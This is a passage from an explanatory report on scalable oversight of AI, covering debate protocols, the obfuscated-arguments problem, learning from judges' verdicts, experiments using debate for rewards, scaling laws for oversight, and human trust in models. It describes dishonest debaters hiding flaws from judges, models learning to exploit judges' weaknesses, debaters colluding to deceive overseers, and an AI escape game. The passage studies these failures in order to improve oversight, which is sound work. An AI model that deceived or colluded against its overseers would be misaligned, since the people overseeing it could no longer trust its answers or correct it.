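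Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even between models from different developers. After allowing for accuracy, they also found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. These are correlations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

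If the pattern holds for current models, it weakens the case for a chain of AI overseers, in which each model trains a slightly more capable one. Burns and colleagues found that such a chain helped with chess puzzles, but hardly with language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. A bank that replaced its director with a highly capable model might get an overseer that is right more often but less likely to notice the mistakes the learner still makes.

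## Judging with the help of debate

A bank director who can't tell which of two long reports is better may still be able to tell whether a single contract contains a certain clause. Debate tries to replace hard judgments like the first with easier ones like the second. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and the overseer decides who has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models to win such debates. Its central hypothesis is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the models' best strategy is to tell the truth, and the overseer's limited attention goes to the one point that matters.

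### Narrowing a dispute to one contract

Suppose the shipping company has 1,024 contracts, and 290 of them let the customer cancel without penalty. Model A claims that the number is 300, and model B disputes this. The debate goes as follows:

1. A divides the contracts into two halves and says how many in each half have the clause, for example 150 and 150. The judge checks that these numbers add up to 300.
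2. The true numbers are 150 and 140, so B points to the second half.
3. A divides the second half in the same way, and B again points to a part with a wrong number.
4. After ten divisions only one contract remains, and A's claim about it is false. The judge reads the contract and finds this out.

A can't avoid this, because two correct numbers can't add up to a wrong total. If A had told the truth from the start, every part that B pointed to would have had the right number, and A would have won. The judge reads one contract instead of 1,024, and even a million contracts would take only 20 divisions.

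Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. To settle how many there are below 2^100, the debaters halve the range 100 times, and the judge then checks whether the one remaining number is prime.

They also proved a general result about a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can check any answer that comes with a short proof. With debate, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

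The theorem assumes that the judge never errs and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater doesn't need unlimited computing power. In one of its protocols, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does only slightly more work than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

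In exchange, the theorems cover fewer problems, only those where a person with enough time could check the whole argument. Debate could therefore save the director years of reading, but the director must still be able to judge each step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with s elementary steps. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to find out which step B disputes, and three more for that step's claimed result and its two inputs. For a million steps, the total is 23 bits. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs.

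The 2023 paper also covers a judge whose answers vary at random. Its result requires that a small change in the judge's probabilities change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of judgments then grows with K² instead of the length of the argument. But the constants are so large that even at K = 1, the published protocol has people judge the disputed step about 20 million times, though a tighter analysis could probably reduce this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong on some questions.

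They used two debaters because the main theorems about checking a single model's claims fail once the computation depends on human judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-model methods to such computations.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also study a single model, but they allow for people who make mistakes when carrying out checks. Because of these mistakes, each extra check makes true claims less likely to pass, as well as false ones. Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person gets it wrong 2% of the time. A false claim then passes seven checks at most about 1% of the time, and a true one 87% of the time. With 20 checks, a true claim passes only 67% of the time. Several small checks can still be better than one big check, because people carry out small checks more reliably.

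### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the contracts example, B could always find the half with the wrong number. A dishonest debater can sometimes prevent this. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the claim is false. But A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. There is no known fast way to do that on an ordinary computer, so B has to guess and will probably lose.

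Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also appeared in experiments with human debaters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B estimates the probability that each of A's claims is true, instead of having to find the flaw. A then has to pick a claim for which B's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

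If A has made ten claims and hidden one flaw among them, B can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. A doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, for which B's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If A hides the flaw again at the next level, B is off by about one point. A's reward depends on the size of B's error, so A gains little.

But an honest A can also lose, because B can cast a little doubt on every step of a delicate argument. The theorem therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed ρ. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument with 50 steps that must all be right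 has ρ = 50. The protocol rejects a true claim if A has no stable argument for it.

The honest debater is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. At ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096, which may be too weak a signal to train on when a debater can win or lose about 1 at the last level. These results come from a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

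### Can the debaters learn the right answer?

These theorems show that the right answer wins if the debaters already know how to argue for it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ask whether debaters can learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. They argue that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned about the world.

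Each round of their protocol has three steps:

1. A question arrives, and one debater, the Proposer, answers yes or no.
2. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, take turns making arguments for and against that answer.
3. The judge decides which answer the debate supports and tells both debaters.

The correct answer is one that a perfect Proposer could defend against every possible reply. The debaters don't know how the judge responds to arguments, but they do know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. A wrong answer counts as a mistake by the Proposer even if the judge accepts it after a poor debate. Nobody tells the debaters which answers were mistakes.

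Earlier work had each debater try to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues show that this can fail badly. In one example, the Proposer has a conclusive argument and an inconclusive one, and the Responder's reply to the inconclusive one decides the verdict. Against a perfect Proposer, every Responder loses every debate, so even a Responder that always gives in counts as optimal. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, it wins every debate against this Responder and never corrects its answer. The Proposer starts this way with probability 1/4, so the expected number of mistakes over T rounds is at least T/4.

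A better goal for the Responder is to minimize regret, which here counts only the debates it lost but could have won. The total number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In this example, the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

Even adversarial debaters that minimize worst-case regret may never learn. In another example, the judge always gives the right answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. There are also infinitely many other questions, and in the worst case any Proposer loses half of its debates about them. A Proposer that guesses at random on the special question forever still minimizes worst-case regret, because its worst case is no worse than any other Proposer's. If every round asks the special question, this Proposer is wrong half the time. Cooperative debaters, who choose their arguments together to find the truth,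 make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer from the first verdict.

The problem in this example comes more from the objective than from the rivalry between the debaters. An adversarial Proposer that remembered the first verdict would make at most one mistake too, but its worst-case regret would be the same, so the objective gives it no reason to remember. Cooperation is also a strong assumption. Developers can program an algorithm to choose both sides' arguments in search of the truth, but debate appeals to safety researchers partly because they can't assume a capable model is honest.

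### The debate learning dimension

How many mistakes must cooperative debaters make? To answer this, Lechner and colleagues draw a tree of the ways in which a series of debates could go. Each point in the tree has a question, and each branch stands for one choice of answer and arguments, followed by a verdict. Every path through the tree has to fit at least one possible judge. The calculation has three steps:

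1. For each path, count the mistakes under whichever fitting judge makes that number largest.
2. Take the smallest count among all the paths, because the debaters choose which path to follow.
3. Find the tree for which this smallest count is largest. That count is the debate learning dimension.

They proved that the dimension equals the number of mistakes that the best possible debaters who don't choose at random make in the worst case. These debaters never find out which of their answers were wrong, so they have to keep a separate count of mistakes for every judge consistent with the verdicts so far.

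For example, suppose every round asks whether the shipping company has committed fraud, and the debaters have 40 possible arguments. Exactly one of them will convince the judge of fraud if there is fraud, and none will if there isn't. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they need up to 20 rounds to try them all. If they alternate between yes and no in the meantime, they make at most 10 mistakes whichever answer is right. No strategy can guarantee fewer, so the dimension is 10.

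### What a few wrong verdicts can do

Suppose the director misses the proof of fraud the first k times a debater presents it. The debaters have to try each argument more than k times before they can rule it out, which takes over 20k rounds. For much of that time they can do little better than guess, so they make on the order of 10k mistakes. Lechner and colleagues proved that for every dimension d there is a case in which k wrong verdicts force on the order of dk mistakes.

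Ordinary online learning is much less fragile. There the learner sees a label after every answer, and if k of the labels are wrong, it makes at most

k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension, the usual measure of how hard a set of functions is to learn this way. With k = 100 and both dimensions equal to 10, this is about 140 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for debate, ignoring constant factors. The 140 counts disagreements with the labels, including the wrong ones. Counting mistakes against the truth instead could add at most another 100.

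However, debate seems no more fragile than other comparison-based feedback. The bound Di and colleagues proved for dueling bandits has a similar term, the number of features times the number of errors.

Lechner and colleagues also give a method in which 4k copies of the learner vote on each answer, and they show that it makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. But if the judge is wrong in 1% of debates and d = 10, 16dk is more than the number of debates, so the bound guarantees nothing. The errors in the lower bound also resemble those of a real overseer with a blind spot, because the director goes wrong exactly when someone presents the decisive evidence.

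### Debate as a source of rewards

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model, the judge, tell right answers from wrong ones. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the stronger model, agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers.

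They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points debate added on a 100-point scale.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
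| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% and 65.2% | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving wrong solutions is especially harmful in training because it rewards the model for bad work.

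Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from the gpt-oss pair. The judge had verified the solution for itself in 67–82% of them when it heard only the proposer, but in 16–31% when a critic was present. The evidence comes from only five pairs, so the two conditions are a well-supported hypothesis, not an established rule.

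The results agree with the theory that debate works when a debater can find a flaw and the judge can check it. But almost the whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable, even though in complexity theory debate gets its power from long exchanges. One reason may be that the judge could already see the whole problem and check the critic's first objection directly, which left little for later rounds to narrow down.

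### As the gap in ability widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between models. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight, then fitted curves relating success in each game to general ability. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven.

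They used these curves to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with each model overseeing a slightly stronger one. The table shows the results for a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

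All four rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate performed best because more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Even so, someone guessing between two answers in a single debate would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

The gap in ability may matter less than whether the judge can use the critic's help. Among the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the Gemini judge was furthest behind its debaters, and it still improved by 14 points. But neither study trained a model on the judges' verdicts, and the results could be worse if a model trained that way learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

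### People who know the model is usually right

Human judges bring their own expectations. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older language model that they knew was right most of the time. By design, it was right on three of each person's four questions.

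Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its answers.

Half of the participants first read a model's arguments for both possible answers, as in a single-turn debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% for the others). They did better when the model was wrong, but they moved less towards its answer in general, and there was no clear sign that they got better at telling when to trust it. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment were more useful, since they led judges to reject more wrong solutions but not more right ones.

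In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model had done better together than either had alone. They found that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

These experiments support Lechner and colleagues' concern about wrong verdicts, though none tested the dk bound. The complexity results assume that the judge can settle the last small question, but the participants in these experiments could read both arguments and still often lacked the knowledge to decide between them.

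### Experts who can only rule out their own field

Sometimes nobody can pick the right answer from all the options, but specialists can each say whether it is the one in their field. Suppose the bank's AI system has to find the main cause of a gap in the shipping company's accounts. The options are fuel contracts, leases, currency trades and insurance, and the bank has a specialist in each. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes picking one specialist at random for each case and asking whether the cause lies in their field. The answer is known if the specialist says yes, and one option is ruled out if they say no.

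The bank can estimate the system's accuracy from the "no" answers alone. With K options, a correct answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out, and a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q̂ is the share of cases in which the system's answer survives, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q̂ − (K − 2)

If there are four options and answers survive 90% of the time, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The formula is unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average.

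These estimates are less precise than those from correct answers. To match the precision of one correct answer, the bank needs 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers, where A is the system's accuracy. That is about 4 with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

Yin and colleagues tested the method with "no" answers generated from known correct ones, rather than given by real specialists. On summaries of medical research, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% from "no" answers and 70.4% from correct ones. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, the estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, and the first had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The researchers also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

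The method depends on specialists being right about their own fields. If 1% of the "no" answers rule out the correct option, and these errors are unrelated to the system's own, a system with 70% accuracy loses about 2 percentage points with four options and 10 with 16. The loss comes only from cases where the system is right and the specialist is wrong, such as when the system correctly blames the leases after the lease specialist has missed the problem.
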